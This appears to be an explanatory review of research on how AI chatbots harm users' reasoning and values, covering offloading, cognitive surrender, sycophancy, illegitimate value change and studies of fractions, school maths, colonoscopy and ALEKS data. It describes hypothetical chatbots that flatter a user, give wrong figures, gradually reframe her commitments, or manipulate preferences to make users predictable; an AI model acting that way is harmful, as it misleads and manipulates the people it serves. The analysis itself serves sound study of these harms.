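# Cognitive and value harms from AI systems: how they differ in mechanism, detectability and reach

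## What counts as harm to a person's thinking or to their values

People now bring schoolwork, medical questions, quarrels and personal decisions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people already use some form of generative AI. Researchers have begun to ask whether this use damages how people think, and whether it changes what they care about in ways they would object to.

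One conversation can harm both a person's thinking and their values. Marta, a hypothetical user, has been offered a job in another city that pays 450 euros a month more than her current one. She lives ten minutes from her father, and after his stroke she promised him that she would stay close. She asks a chatbot whether to take the job. It tells her that rent would be 200 euros a month higher, which would leave her 250 better off. Rent would actually be 600 higher, leaving her 150 worse off. She could check the listings in a minute but doesn't, and she ends the conversation more confident in her calculations than she was before. If this happens once, it is a mistake, but if she comes to handle money questions this way, she loses the habit of checking and, with it, her sense of when a figure looks wrong.

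Marta also mentions her father, typing in a tired moment that he can be demanding. The next reply describes her promise as guilt, and so do the replies after it, each expressing her mood a little more strongly than she did. None of them contains an argument that such promises are not binding. Forty messages later, she thinks of the promise as pressure her father put on her and no longer considers it in her decision.

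The decline in Marta's checking is a cognitive harm, meaning a lasting or repeated worsening of how a person reasons, learns, checks claims or judges their own certainty. The fading of the promise is a value harm, meaning a change in what a person values, judges right or feels committed to that they did not choose and would not endorse if they saw how it came about. The change would not be a value harm if Marta reread the conversation, saw how the word "guilt" had come into it, and still stood by her new view.

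Cognitive and value harms both affect autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives of one's own that do not come from manipulation or deception, and agency is the ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence (understanding, planning, self-regulation) supports both. Cognitive harm wears down competence, while value harm damages authenticity. The two harms are connected because a person who weighs reasons badly is also less able to tell whether a new conviction is their own.

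### When losing a skill or changing one's mind does no harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, defines disempowerment by inaccurate beliefs, inauthentic value judgements and actions out of line with a person's values. It therefore counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only when the person needed that skill to see, judge or act well. Its example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but is no worse off because they have GPS. The study treats deference in the same way, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes willingly hand over authority without harm.

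By this criterion, Marta can safely forget long division but not her rough idea of typical rents, which she needs in order to notice when a figure is wrong. One weakness of the criterion is that whether she needs a skill depends on how reliable the tool is and whether she will always have it. A navigator whose receiver has failed, for example, has to navigate by the stars again. AI systems add a further complication, because people need some of the skills they hand over to a system in order to supervise it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers argue that declining decision-making skills could weaken human oversight of AI in critical sectors, though evidence on effects of that size is still lacking.

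Values can also change without harm. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and a person's own will as ways that preferences change. When Marta learns what the rent really is and wants the job less, her new preference is better informed than her old one. When a person moves to the coast and slowly comes to love sailing, the new preference is no more informed or rational than the old one, but few people would find the change regrettable. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation. It also gives weight to what people want their own preferences to become. If Marta wished she cared less about her father's approval, helping her to care less would be a service to her.

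In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann proposes that a value change is illegitimate when something removes or significantly impedes the person's ability to direct the change and correct its course. This test concerns process harm, which lies in how a person is influenced, rather than outcome harm, which lies in what the person comes to believe or do. A value change can therefore be illegitimate even if the new value is a good one.

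Suppose Marta had asked for the best case against keeping her promise, slept on it, talked to her father and then decided that the promise no longer held. She could have stopped or turned back at each step, so the change would have been legitimate. In the conversation she actually had, she never knew that a change was under way, so she had no chance to correct it. This can happen without anyone intending it. An assistant has to predict what its user wants, and Ammann points out that it can perform better by making the user more predictable. Her example is an assistant that narrows someone's tastes until they always ask for burger and fries. In the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she adds that AI systems should not block legitimate changes either. A chatbot that kept steering Marta back to her promise after she had carefully decided against it would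 also wrong her.

The test becomes unreliable when the change also affects the person's wish to correct it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially never wants to see them, but once he believes in them, he always wants to see them. In the paper's model, he rates the first exposure at −100 points, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each later exposure at +100. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them, over more than two steps, will therefore always make him a believer.

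Now suppose that Bob can still turn back. Nothing external stops him from closing the app, reading something else or asking a friend, but he no longer wants to. Ammann could answer that the exposure impaired his self-direction early on, before the new outlook settled, and in a case as crude as Bob's that seems right. But that answer relies on trusting the earlier Bob over the later one, and the test itself gives no reason to do so. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story around the example, while keeping its mathematics, can make the same influence look welcome. Ammann's test sorts the clear cases well enough, but it is weakest on slow changes that leave a person content.

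### Attitudes, moral judgements, value priorities and commitments

In everyday speech, "values" covers several things that an AI system might change separately. An attitude is a view on one issue, such as Marta's opinion that employers should pay for relocation. A moral judgement is a verdict on one act, such as her view that her brother did wrong by never visiting. A value priority is the weight she gives one general value relative to another, such as caring for family relative to getting on in her career. A commitment is something she considers herself bound by, such as a relationship, a principle or the promise to her father. A chatbot could change her mind about relocation costs without changing any of the others, so an experiment that finds a change in attitude doesn't by itself show a change in priorities.

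Much research on value priorities relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs tied to feeling. They refer to desirable goals, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and hold across situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern particular actions or objects. Each person ranks their values, and the ranking guides what they do when values conflict. Schwartz identifies ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The circle has two main oppositions: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance) against self-transcendence (the welfare of others). Marta's choice between achievement and benevolence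 largely involves the second. Schwartz also observes that people are rarely aware of their values unless a decision brings two of them into conflict, which suggests how a person's ranking could change without their noticing.

Earlier surveys usually inferred people's values from their answers to sets of attitude questions about religion, politics or work. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) attributes the piecemeal picture of values in most studies to this practice, and proposes a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory instead.

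### Offloading, surrender and sycophancy

Cognitive offloading means handing a defined part of a mental task to a tool while keeping control of the whole. Using a calculator is the standard example. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) contrasts it with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. If Marta has the chatbot work out her income tax and then fits the result into her own budget, she is offloading. If she asks whether she should go, reads "yes" and from then on thinks of going as her own conclusion, she has surrendered the judgement. Offloading often helps because it frees attention for other things, though it can weaken a skill if the person no longer gets to practise it. Surrender is more immediately risky because the person's answer is then only as good as the system's.

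Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It comes partly from training. Developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and Sharma and colleagues note that these ratings can reward agreement or flattery over accuracy. A sycophantic reply can harm a person's thinking or their values. For example, confirming Marta's budget leaves her overconfident about a sum, while affirming her irritation with her father may weaken a commitment.

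### Who can notice a harm, and how far it spreads

How detectable a harm is depends on who is looking and what they can check. Marta could catch the error in the rent figure by opening a listings page. She probably wouldn't notice the change in how she thinks of her promise, though a stranger reading the transcript might notice within a minute that the word "guilt" keeps recurring. Neither of them could tell from the transcript whether she checks figures less than she did a year ago. Finding that out would take a test, and a decline across a whole country would show up only in population data.

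In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) use "drift" for gradual shifts in belief, confidence and behaviour over repeated conversations. They argue that users are probably unaware of these shifts, partly because fluent and agreeable replies raise confidence without adding evidence. The paper offers a framework for research, so this remains a well-motivated conjecture.

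Developers and academics have their own reasons for missing such harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that a violent or hateful message can be identified from its text, while detecting a threat to someone's cognition may require following a whole conversation, or many. They searched titles and abstracts in the 2025 proceedings of leading AI conferences by keyword. Of about 18,000 articles, 10 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health, and none with the loss of skills. This method will overlook some work, but hardly enough to explain such low numbers.

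Reach covers how many people a harm affects, how strongly and for how long, and whether it moves them all the same way. Even a small share of a large user base can be many people. About 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs consistent with psychosis or mania, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* converts to roughly 490,000 people, though the figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT use caused those signs. Effects can also pass to people who never use a chatbot. In one example from Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, AI makes a relative more certain about politics, and that relative lowers the standard of evidence for a whole household. Direction matters because slight pushes add up across a population when everyone is pushed the same way, but can cancel out when they are scattered.

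### What an experiment can show

In a survey of 666 people, Gerlich found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a survey taken at a single moment cannot show whether the tools lowered critical thinking or whether people who already disliked effortful thinking took to them more readily.

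A randomised experiment can separate them, because chance decides who uses the AI. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people to two groups of 100. One group practises budgeting problems with a chatbot, and the control group practises without it. During practice, the chatbot group averages 18 of 20 problems right and the control group 14. Both groups then solve 20 fresh problems without AI, and the chatbot group averages 12 right while the control group averages 14. Researchers who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that the chatbot helped and missed the harm.

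To judge the size of that loss, researchers divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation here is 4, the effect size is d = (14 − 12) / 4 = 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the control group about 36% of the time. The number of participants affects how likely it is that the gap is due to luck. With 100 people in each group, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about half a problem, so a gap of two is hard to explain by luck. With ten in each group, luck alone would typically produce a gap of nearly two.

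Averages can also hide the people who are harmed most. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the European think tank CFG, makes this point about research on social media. If a chatbot caused one user in a hundred to lose 10 of the 20 points and had no effect on the others, the group average would fall by 0.1 and d would be 0.025, which almost any study would report as no effect.

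Researchers have begun to test people's unaided performance outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one, since other things may have changed in those months. Still, the study had a firm standard to measure against, because a tumour is either present or absent.

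There is no equally firm standard for judging changes in values. A listing can show whether Marta is wrong about the rent in the other city, but not how much a promise to a father should weigh. Her new view can be compared only with what she valued before, and it is disputed why the earlier view should have authority. Philosophers face the same question over dementia. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) asks whether carers should follow the values a patient used to hold or the patient's current outlook. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be of much use.

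A commenter on Ammann's essay on illegitimate value change suggests another standard, which is what the person would have come to value had the AI system never acted. Its drawback is that it also counts against good changes that only the AI would have brought about. It suits experiments, though, because a control group shows how people's values develop without the chatbot. But this comparison only works for averages over many people, so nobody can say what Marta would have made of her promise without those forty messages.

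## Ten minutes of AI help with fractions, and what people could do afterwards

Fraction problems have right answers, so researchers can measure fairly directly whether people do worse at them after using a chatbot. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, participants practised either with or without an AI assistant. After roughly ten minutes, those with the assistant lost access to it, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone.

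In the first experiment, about 350 people worked through twelve fraction problems that started with 3/5 + 1/4 and grew harder. The AI group had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5 beside each problem. The model already had the problem and its solution, so anyone who asked for the answer got it at once. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people lost no money by skipping problems. The AI group solved fewer of the three final problems than the control group and skipped more of them.

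One of those final problems was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, which simplifies to 11/12 × 3/5, or 11/20. The same problem had come up during practice a few minutes earlier, when the control group had to work on it alone but the AI group could have had the AI solve it.

The second experiment repeated the first with about 670 people and some extra controls. Three warm-up problems measured everyone's skill beforehand. The control group now had a sidebar too, with worked examples, and it also vanished before the test. The AI group again did worse. Because more people may have dropped out of one group than the other, Liu and colleagues ran a separate check on those who had solved all three warm-up problems. Among them, the AI group solved 78% of the final problems and the control group 85%, a gap that luck alone would produce about three times in a hundred. The skip rates, 7% and 5%, were too close to tell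 apart. (The counts reported for this check are off by a few people, which is too little to matter.)

In the third experiment, the researchers paid 201 people $3.40 each to spend about 13 minutes on reading comprehension questions like those in the SAT, the American college admission test. Each question paired two short texts, for example on whether esports are sports, and asked how the author of the second would respond to the first. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three without it. The researchers excluded people who had failed an attention check or the warm-up question, which left 168. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the control group 89%, an effect size of d = 0.42. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%.

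### Lost ability, lost motivation or annoyance

The skip rates roughly show how much of the gap comes from giving up. If skipped reading questions were scored as wrong, as skipped problems were in the fraction experiments, skipping accounts for 7 of the 13 points between the groups and wrong answers account for the other 6. Of the questions they attempted, the AI group got about 17% wrong and the control group about 10%. For the skilled participants in the second experiment, wrong answers account for 5 points of the 7-point gap.

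The fall in accuracy is therefore better supported than the fall in persistence. Skipping was rare in the reading experiment. The AI group skipped roughly 20 of 255 questions, and the control group skipped two or three of about 250. When the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, though the difference from the control group remained.

Wrong answers don't prove lost ability either, since a bored person might guess. The researchers counted a reading answer as a skip if it came in under five seconds, but a careless guess after ten seconds counted as an attempt. Adults are also unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. More likely, the control group improved by doing a dozen problems unaided and the AI group missed that practice, which would explain most of the gap.

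Annoyance at losing the assistant could produce the same pattern. The researchers tried to address this by taking away the control group's sidebar too, and the AI group knew from the start that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems. But the sidebar held only general tips, or worked examples that participants had already seen, so losing it can't have been much like losing an assistant that answers everything. In the second experiment, the researchers also encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and people with a half-filled sheet of paper in front of them may well persist longer. The effect also appeared in the first experiment, without that encouragement, so the encouragement can't be the whole explanation.

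Liu and colleagues favour an explanation based on expectations. When an assistant finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect such tasks to take less time, and working alone then feels harder than it did before. That makes them more likely to hand over the next task, which shifts their expectations further. They also lose the experience of struggling with a problem and getting through it, which teaches people what they are capable of. Someone who has never learned that they can solve a hard problem after five minutes has little reason to keep trying for that long.

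The higher skip rates fit the expectations account, and so does the appearance of the effect in two quite different kinds of task. But each experiment compared one fully helpful assistant with none. No group had a slow assistant, or one that declined every third request, so the data can't separate the effect of instant answers from the effect of missed practice. If people who got the same solutions after a two-minute wait persisted as much afterwards as people who had no assistant, that would be good evidence for this account.

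The researchers tested participants immediately after removing the assistant, but not an hour or a day later. In flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, a blogger objects that a ten-minute session with a preloaded bot shows how fast dependence sets in under engineered conditions, but little about ordinary use, where access comes and goes and answers vary in quality. The objection is fair about duration, because a cognitive harm has to be lasting or repeated, and the study measured the effect only once, right after a short session. Liu and colleagues worry that the effect could become a harm if people met the same conditions every day, but they also leave open that it might fade as people get used to the tool.

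### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the second experiment, participants reported how they had used the assistant. Those who had asked it directly for answers did worse on the final problems than any other group, including those who had used it for hints. They also did worse than they had in the warm-up. At first glance, getting answers seems to do the damage, and an assistant that only gave hints would be safe.

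However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have differed from the others from the start. Someone who finds fractions tedious, or who wants to finish a paid task quickly, is more likely both to ask for the answer and to give up later, whatever the assistant does. The warm-up scores can correct for differences in skill but not in patience. The drop from the warm-up to the final problems is also hard to interpret, because each warm-up problem needed only one operation while two of the three final problems needed more. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as a tentative reason to study assistants that give hints.

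In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised comparison of an assistant that gives answers and one that withholds them, in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

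The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. The control classes had their notes and textbook. A second set of classes had "GPT Base", a chat window running GPT-4 with an instruction to help with the problem at hand. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same window but gave GPT-4 the correct solution and usual mistakes for each problem, supplied by teachers, and an instruction to give hints and never the full solution.

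| Condition | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

The scores for the two AI conditions are the control average plus the estimated effect of each tool. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, but GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group on the exam. Because the control average was low, this difference was about 5 points out of 100. Exam scores had a standard deviation of about 28 points, so the effect is small (d of about 0.2). GPT Tutor students did about as well on the exam as the control group, despite their large gain in practice.

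This comparison does not depend on which students like asking for answers, but the two tools differ in accuracy as well as in hints. Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the students' most common message, a request for the answer, ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. Most students seem to have copied its answers, which is close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. Its arithmetic slips, which high school students could have caught, lowered their practice scores about as much as its errors of reasoning did. The students also did not do especially badly on exam problems whose practice counterparts GPT Base tended to solve by faulty reasoning, as they should have if it had taught them wrong methods.

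The school study also addresses some of the doubts about the fraction experiments. The exam counted towards students' final grades, so indifference is a weaker explanation for their results than for those of people paid a few dollars regardless of how they did. The practice score counted too, which gave students a reason to copy. But the exam came at the end of the same 90 minutes, so this experiment cannot show how long the deficit lasts either. It measured how much students learned from one practice session, and those who learned less may catch up later.

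Some evidence covers a longer period. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, Hamsa Bastani describes another study, of people training at a game who could call up AI help whenever they wanted. Their performance gap persisted for weeks after the training ended. To study longer periods, researchers have had to use records that schools and hospitals were already collecting, such as those of the online maths platform ALEKS.

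### Polish endoscopists after three months with AI

The participants in these experiments were either learning something or using a skill they seldom need. Doctors who have practised for decades are a harder test, because they have much less left to learn and more skill to lose. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 such doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

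At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers could then compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to the system.

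Before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a fall of about 6%, meaning six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the size of the drop is quite uncertain. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said they had expected a small effect at most and thought the result reflected a real change in behaviour. Their paper suggests that doctors who are used to the system's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them.

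But the doctors also became busier in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they search for polyps.

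The patients may also have changed. The detection rate is the share of patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma, and no one knows how many patients actually had one. If people from the waiting list had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen with no loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know the reason for referral in more than a third of cases. In the second period, doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is higher than the unaided rate in the same months but lower than the 28.4% from before the system arrived. Fewer adenomas among the patients would explain the lower figure, although the difference from 28.4% is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using the system had made the doctors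 worse in the unaided examinations that served as the comparison.

The drop was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among five female doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen male doctors, a change that luck could easily explain. The centres with the highest rates beforehand fell furthest. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, in which a group that did unusually well partly by luck tends to fall back afterwards. This explains the unevenness better than the overall decline, since nobody chose these four centres for their high rates. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

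On its own, the colonoscopy study makes a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors plausible but does not establish it. A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence, and Budzyń and colleagues call for one. Liu and colleagues did randomly assign their participants, but those participants had only minutes of exposure and nothing at stake. The two results point in the same direction but may reflect different processes. An endoscopist who stops searching the edges of the screen has changed a habit of attention, while someone who copies answers to fraction problems has missed some practice.

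### Why people don't notice

Students do better while they have the assistant. On practice problems, students with GPT Base scored 42 out of 100, compared with 28 for students without it. Those practice scores wouldn't suggest that the next exam would go badly, and it would take a comparison between classes to show the loss in exam performance.

Bastani and colleagues asked their students after each session how it had gone. The GPT Base students did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam than the control group. The GPT Tutor students thought they had done significantly better, though they hadn't. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether their participants noticed anything, but part of their explanation is that people judge their own ability from experience of working unaided, which the assistant takes away.

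Knowing that AI help can hurt learning may not do much to stop people from overusing it. According to Hamsa Bastani in Knowledge at Wharton, people training at a game said in interviews that they knew too much AI help would hurt their learning. One said it would not win them games against humans later. They still asked for help when they reached a difficult position, because the harm from one more click was too small to notice and the help came immediately.

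The endoscopists had better information than most people because clinics track detection rates, but a doctor who overlooks an adenoma has no sign of it at the time. A typical doctor in the study did about 40 unaided examinations in each period. For that doctor, a six-point drop would mean finding adenomas in 9 patients instead of 11, a difference that often occurs by chance. Budzyń and colleagues considered the numbers too small to judge any single doctor, and they could see a decline only by pooling 1,443 examinations.

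## Ten years of online maths exercises before and after ChatGPT

More than four million students a year do maths exercises on ALEKS, a platform from the publisher McGraw Hill that logs how long they spend on each problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses 3.2 million records from these logs to look for signs that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had changed how students study. The records run from mid-2015 to mid-2025 and cover fifth grade to college algebra.

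Nobody had assigned students to use or avoid a chatbot, and the logs don't show who used one. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2022 would have the same problem as the colonoscopy study, because much else changed in those years, including a pandemic that closed schools. The researchers therefore ran a quasi-experiment, which uses an existing difference in place of random assignment. Here, the difference was that students can easily give some ALEKS problems to a chatbot but not others.

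Word problems are easy to answer with a chatbot. For example, one might ask how much water a chemist must add to 6 litres of a 20% salt solution to bring it down to 15%. A student can paste the question into a chatbot and copy back "2 litres" within seconds. A graph problem asks the student to read a plot and then move points or lines on the screen. There is no text to paste, and a student who sent the chatbot a screenshot would still have to draw the graph. If chatbots had changed how students study, time spent on word problems should have fallen after 2022 while time spent on graph problems stayed about the same.

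One of the researchers sorted 100 randomly chosen problems by hand, and a language model put 86 of them in the same groups. The model then sorted the full set. Some problems must have ended up in the wrong group, but such mistakes usually make a difference between groups look smaller than it is.

### What the regression removes

The researchers averaged the logarithm of study time for each topic in each quarter of a year, and fitted this equation:

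Y(j, q) = δ(j) + τ(q) + β × W(j) × T(q) + u(j, q)

Y(j, q) is the average log time on topic j in quarter q. With logarithms, β measures proportional change, so a drop from 100 seconds to 90 counts the same as a drop from 300 to 270.

δ(j) is a constant for each topic that removes lasting differences between topics, such as mixture problems always taking longer than simple proportions. τ(q) is a constant for each quarter that removes whatever affected all topics alike that quarter, such as a weaker year group, a summer term or a faster website. W(j) is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. T(q) is 0 until ChatGPT's release and then rises by 1 each quarter. β is the rate at which time on word problems moved away from time on graph problems after the release, and u(j, q) is the variation that nothing else in the equation accounts for.

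Suppose average time fell from 240 seconds to 160 on word problems and from 300 to 270 on graph problems. Word problems then took 0.67 times as long as before, and graph problems 0.9 times as long. Dividing 0.67 by 0.9 gives 0.74, so word problems took about 26% less time relative to graph problems. The regression makes the same comparison across hundreds of topics at once. It cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of anything else that began around the end of 2022 and affected only word problems.

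For college students, β was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time per quarter. Over the eleven quarters to mid-2025, this compounds to a fall of 26.8% (exp(11 × −0.0284) − 1 = −0.268). The published figure of 26.9% was calculated with more decimal places.

| Students | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% (no detectable change) | −8.8% to +6.7% |
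| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Time spent on graph problems held steady, so the gap came from word problems. The difference between age groups is also consistent with chatbot use, since older students do more of their work alone and can open a chatbot without asking anyone.

These percentages come from a model in which the change grows linearly over time. A model with a single drop at ChatGPT's release gave 10% for college and 14% for high school, because it averages the early quarters, when little had changed, with the later ones. A model that allowed the trend to curve gave about 42% for both. The decline appears in every model, but the intervals in the table understate the uncertainty about its size by 2025.

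Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems, so the drop after 2022 can't be a continuation of that trend. Adjusting for the trend raises the estimates to about 36% for college and 37% for high school, though Rismanchian and colleagues caution that it was partly cyclical and might not have continued.

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a reprinted column by the education reporter Jill Barshay, reports that students spent about four minutes on each word problem before ChatGPT and less than three after. It adds that the researchers think some students who spend only seconds on a problem are pulling the average down. If seven attempts in eight still took four minutes and the eighth took 20 seconds, the average log time would fall enough to register as a 27% decline. A minority of students whose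 studying had changed completely could therefore produce this drop, while most worked as before.

### The same problems with a supervisor in the room

Students might have become faster at word problems for a harmless reason, such as better teaching. To check this, Rismanchian and colleagues used 12.2 million response times from the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Some students take the test in a campus testing centre, supervised by a proctor, and others take it unsupervised on their own computers.

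In unsupervised tests, time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. In supervised tests, the relative time didn't change, and the interval was −3.0% to +3.1%, so any undetected decline is probably small. If students had become faster at word problems, their times would have fallen in supervised tests too.

On a small set of randomly assigned questions, the odds of a correct answer to an unsupervised word problem rose by 85% relative to graph problems. If students had simply lost patience with long questions and hurried through them when unsupervised, their answers would probably have got worse, so outside help is by far the most likely explanation. Friends and homework websites could also have provided help, but they had been available for years before 2022.

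### Whether students learned less

Faster work is a cognitive harm only if students learned less. New college students usually take the placement test once without supervision, practise on ALEKS, and then take it again. The second test measures what they retained. The test software picks nearly all of the 30 questions based on how the student is doing, which would distort a comparison between years. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore used only the questions assigned independently of the student's performance, about one in 30, which left 6,698 supervised answers.

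On these questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of later to earlier odds is 0.56 to 0.98 (p = 0.037).

Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* reported that students were "25% less likely" to answer word problems correctly. This confuses odds with probability. The 25% is a reduction in the odds, which are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of an incorrect one. If students get 60% of problems right, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Reducing them by 25% gives 1.125, which corresponds to a probability of 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%. A correct answer is then about 12% less likely. With the same baseline, the confidence interval runs from about 46% to just under 60%, so the true loss could be large or close to nothing.

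FutureEd reports that students used to get about 80% of these supervised word problems right and now get about 60%, and calls this a roughly 25% reduction in the odds. That fall is a 25% reduction in probability, but it reduces the odds by 62.5%, from 4 to 1.5. A 25% reduction in the odds would have lowered the success rate only to 75%. The column's figures seem to come from a chart of yearly averages. Unlike the regression, such a chart doesn't correct for which problems came up each year, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

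The retention result is much less secure than the one on study time. The 6,698 answers are spread over 66 problems and 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five per problem per quarter. The researchers shuffled the labels "word" and "graph" among the problems 1,000 times and reran the regression after each shuffle. The shuffled labels produced an effect at least as large as the real one in 5.6% of runs, or in 2.7% when the researchers swapped labels only among problems of similar difficulty. The result therefore meets the usual 5% threshold only in the second test.

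Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only chatbot use can explain why word-problem scores fell under supervision and rose without it. But the pattern could also have two separate causes, with chatbots raising the unsupervised scores and something else lowering the supervised ones. Suppose that students who missed school during the pandemic read less well. In the testing centre, they would do worse on word problems but about as well as before on graph problems, which involve less reading. At home, they could paste the word problems into a chatbot and do better than earlier students had.

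Some evidence counts against this explanation. Weaker readers would probably have needed more time on supervised word problems, but supervised times didn't change. *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI*, a conference abstract on ALEKS data, also compares kinds of problem and reports that retention dropped by more than 5% on the tenth of problems where study time had fallen most, and by less than 0.5% on the rest. Poor reading would explain this difference only if the problems where study time fell most were also the wordiest.

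Even so, no one can use the data to trace a single student from pasting a practice question into a chatbot to failing it later. The study times and test scores come from different groups of students, and AI use is inferred in both. The paper treats the pattern as a sign of cognitive surrender across a population, but study times can't show how carefully anyone read the chatbot's answer. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth, Rismanchian, has interned there. The result isn't obviously good for the company, because it implies that ALEKS credits students with knowledge they don't have. But outsiders can get the data only on request, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when FutureEd's column appeared.

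### Similar findings elsewhere

No one seems to have independently replicated the ALEKS analysis yet. The closest study covers nearly all the secondary school students in one county in central China. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) combined 30 months of school records with a survey in which 26,811 students said when they had first used generative AI. Teachers had told the students to look up the registration dates in their apps. The researchers then compared the change in students' results after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

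Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores in the high school and college entrance exams fell by 24% and 18%, and those losses took about two years to reach their full size. This partly answers whether students catch up later, which the short experiments left open. The loss was smaller for later users, falling from about 25% after five months of use in early 2023 to about 16% by mid-2025.

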